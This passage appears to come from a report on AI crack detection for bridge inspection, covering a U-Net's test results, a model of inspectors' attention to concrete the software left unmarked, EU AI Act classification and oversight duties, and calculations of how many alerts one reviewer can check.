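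The model is a U-Net trained on 24,457 small image tiles from eight bridges. Murata's team weighted errors on cracks nine times as heavily as errors on the background, so that training would favour finding cracks over avoiding false alarms. The program then deletes any marked patch smaller than 4 mm². At the resolution they used, about 0.25 mm per pixel, this removes isolated one-pixel-wide lines shorter than about 16 mm.

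The researchers tested the model on six deck images kept out of training. They counted a crack pixel as found if the software marked a pixel within 0.3 mm of it, and used the same tolerance to calculate precision.

| Test image | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 46% |
| 2 | 59% | 73% |
| 3 | 70% | 62% |
| 4 | 65% | 74% |
| 5 (white salt deposits) | 53% | 49% |
| 6 (white salt deposits) | 55% | 34% |

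On average, the software missed about 39% of the crack pixels, but Murata's team reports that it rarely missed a whole continuous crack. Both can be true because a broken line still shows an inspector roughly where the crack runs. However, the team based the second finding on looking at overlays and did not publish a count of whole cracks found and missed, which would be the most useful number for an inspector. They also do not say whether the test images came from different bridges than the training images, so the software may do worse on a new bridge than these results suggest.

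Like Kompanets and colleagues, Murata's team accepts false alarms to avoid misses. People grow less alert during a long search, and a crack they overlook may stay hidden until the next inspection five years later. The team adds that the number of false alarms must stay manageable, but does not say how many that is.

### What happens to the unmarked concrete

Under the framework, inspectors remain responsible for examining the deck up close, yet the expected benefit is that they can check the most suspicious places instead of searching exhaustively. The two are hard to reconcile. Inspectors who concentrate on the marked lines will probably look less carefully at the rest of the deck, but searching all of it as carefully as before would save little effort.

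Suppose the software marks a share *r* of the cracks, the inspector confirms a share *c* of those, and the inspector finds a share *q* of the unmarked ones. Then

share of cracks found = *rc* + (1 − *r*)*q*

The table assumes that inspectors confirm 95% of the correctly marked cracks and that without AI they would find 65% of all cracks, the Purdue figure for painted steel.

| Share of cracks the software marks | Inspector finds 65% of unmarked cracks | Inspector finds 30% | Inspector finds none |
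|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 82% | 76% |
| 60% | 83% | 69% | 57% |
| 40% | 77% | 56% | 38% |

A good detector improves the inspection even if the inspector ignores everything the software left unmarked, but with a weak detector, a moderate loss of attention makes the result worse than using no software. The first column is also optimistic, because people and software tend to miss the same difficult cracks.

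Nobody has measured *q* for this framework. Murata's team has not tested it with inspectors and leaves field evaluation to future work. Earlier research on soldiers' headset cues suggests that *q* would fall, but it doesn't show by how much for an inspector.

The researchers hope that showing candidates instead of verdicts will reduce over-reliance. This may work for marked lines, which the inspector has to judge, but it does less for unmarked concrete, where there is nothing to judge. Inspectors could protect *q* by searching the deck before they see the marks, but would then save little or no searching time.

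### Whether the EU AI Act treats inspection tools as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for AI systems it classes as *high-risk*. A system can be classed this way if its use falls under Annex III, a closed list. The list's entry on critical infrastructure covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

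Samsami concludes that software for assessing a bridge's condition falls outside the list, because the list does not name structures or extend to inspection. This is a natural reading, but the result is odd because engineers would consider that software more critical to safety than most of what the Act covers.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) make the answer less certain. For infrastructure AI to be high-risk under the draft, it must directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, and its user must be an organisation that a member state has designated as critical. Several examples in the draft, and in the Commission's online version of it, resemble inspection tools:

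| Example | Commission's draft view |
|---|---|
| AI that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges | High-risk |
| AI that detects worn parts in critical infrastructure | Performs a safety function |
| Predictive maintenance for roads, as one safety measure among several | Not high-risk |
| Patrol robots in heating plants that can only detect problems | Not high-risk |
| AI that checks photographs of newly installed electricity meters | Not high-risk |

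A crack detector resembles both the second and third examples. It looks for damage that could lead to a collapse, but it usually only informs people who have other ways of finding that damage. The Commission also tells companies to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

Most crack-detection tools are therefore probably not high-risk while regular inspections continue alongside them. The case for classing a tool as high-risk is stronger if a designated road authority relies on it to monitor a weak bridge and decide when to stop traffic. A supplier could not avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human reviewer, because the Commission's draft explicitly rules this out.

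*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since changed the definition behind these examples. A component is now a safety component if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Lawmakers wanted to leave out AI that only assists users, improves efficiency or does quality control unrelated to safety. A supplier that sells a crack detector as a way to write reports faster would therefore have a better case for exemption than one that promises to prevent collapses, although both detectors could still count as safety components if their failure would endanger health, safety or property.

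The Commission published its draft in May 2026, two months before that law took effect. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) described the draft as non-binding and reported that a final version was planned for the end of 2026.

### The timetable, and duties that apply anyway

The same law postponed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, for the uses in Annex III, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. AI built into rail systems belongs to the second group, but most of the requirements will apply to it through railway law rather than directly.

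A type of system already on the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly. This spares suppliers a sudden cost but gives them a reason to keep an old crack detector when a redesigned one might miss fewer cracks.

Site cameras may be regulated more strictly than crack detectors. Annex III also covers software that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour, and Samsami finds that a site-safety system that profiles individual workers is high-risk, with no exemption. A separate ban on inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025. Samsami considers it unsettled whether those exceptions cover software that detects fatigue. The Commission's draft treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion, which suggests that the ban would not apply to detecting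 it.

In the European Union, companies that supply or use AI of any risk class must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account what the staff already know and the setting in which they will use it. For a bridge owner, a sensible measure would be to show inspectors cracks that the software missed. But companies do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding, so a short general course might be enough to comply.

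### What the oversight article asks for

Article 14 of the AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

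The Act also requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A bridge owner could sensibly adopt these requirements voluntarily for a crack detector that is not high-risk. However, a reviewer who has three seconds to look at an output can make little use of the ability to reverse it.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, Article 14 normally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other uses, the article doesn't specify how many people must check the output or how long they should have.

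According to Samsami, American and European rules both rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes but do not specify how much oversight is needed. Samsami argues that an organisation should state how much output its reviewers can check, compare that with how much the software produces, and keep records that an auditor can test. The US railway waiver is similarly imprecise, because it requires a prompt check of the data but sets no limit in hours.

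Samsami's paper is a legal analysis built around a hypothetical purchase of an AI platform. It draws on earlier research on automation bias but does not test whether stating a ratio reduces mistakes. It also gives no worked numerical example.

### How many alerts one person can check

The basic calculation is

reviewers needed = (alerts per hour × seconds per alert) / seconds of checking per reviewer per hour

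In the earlier example, 10,000 image tiles produced 585 alerts, of which 90 were real. If a reviewer needs 15 seconds to dismiss a false alert and a minute to confirm and record a real one, checking them all takes about 3 hours 34 minutes, an average of 22 seconds per alert. A reviewer who spends 45 minutes of each hour checking can handle about 123 alerts an hour and needs about 4¾ hours for the bridge.

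These timings are invented, and an owner would have to measure real ones. They still show how quickly a review can become a formality:

| Alerts assigned per hour | Time available for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45 seconds | 0.5 |
| 120 | 22.5 seconds | 1.0 |
| 300 | 9 seconds | 2.4 |
| 600 | 4.5 seconds | 4.9 |

At 600 alerts an hour, one reviewer would have six seconds per alert, slightly less than the Siemens workers took per circuit board. A company could assign that workload and still truthfully say that a person reviews every alert.

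Checks on the bridge itself take longer. If an inspector needed two minutes to reach and examine each marked spot, 585 alerts would take 19½ hours. The total would be lower because neighbouring tiles often show the same crack, but the candidate-only framework still needs a limit on alerts per deck.

The same figures can be used to estimate the cost of accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. Suppose engineers lower the software's threshold so that it marks 95 of the 100 cracked tiles instead of 90, but also raises 990 false alerts instead of 495. Checking everything would then take about 5 hours 43 minutes. The owner would pay for roughly 26 extra minutes of work for each additional cracked tile marked, which is a small expense if any of those cracks is dangerous.

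The result changes if the owner allows no extra time, because the reviewer then has about 12 seconds per alert instead of 22. If this raises the share of real cracks that the reviewer wrongly dismisses from 5% to 10%, the reviewer confirms 85.5 real cracks on average before and after the change (90 × 0.95 = 95 × 0.90). Murata's team is therefore right about how serious the two errors are relative to each other only if someone pays for the extra checking time.

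Enough time does not guarantee good decisions either. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists took longer when they saw the AI's predictions and did no better on average. An owner who records only minutes per alert could not tell careful reviewers from slow ones, so the owner should also record how reviewers perform on planted test images.

The budget also has to cover checks of tiles that the software passed. At five seconds each, checking a random tenth would take another 78 minutes and find, at best, about one of the ten missed cracks. Sampling is therefore a poor way to find cracks on one bridge, but samples from 20 similar bridges would contain about 20 missed cracks, enough to estimate roughly how often the software misses them.
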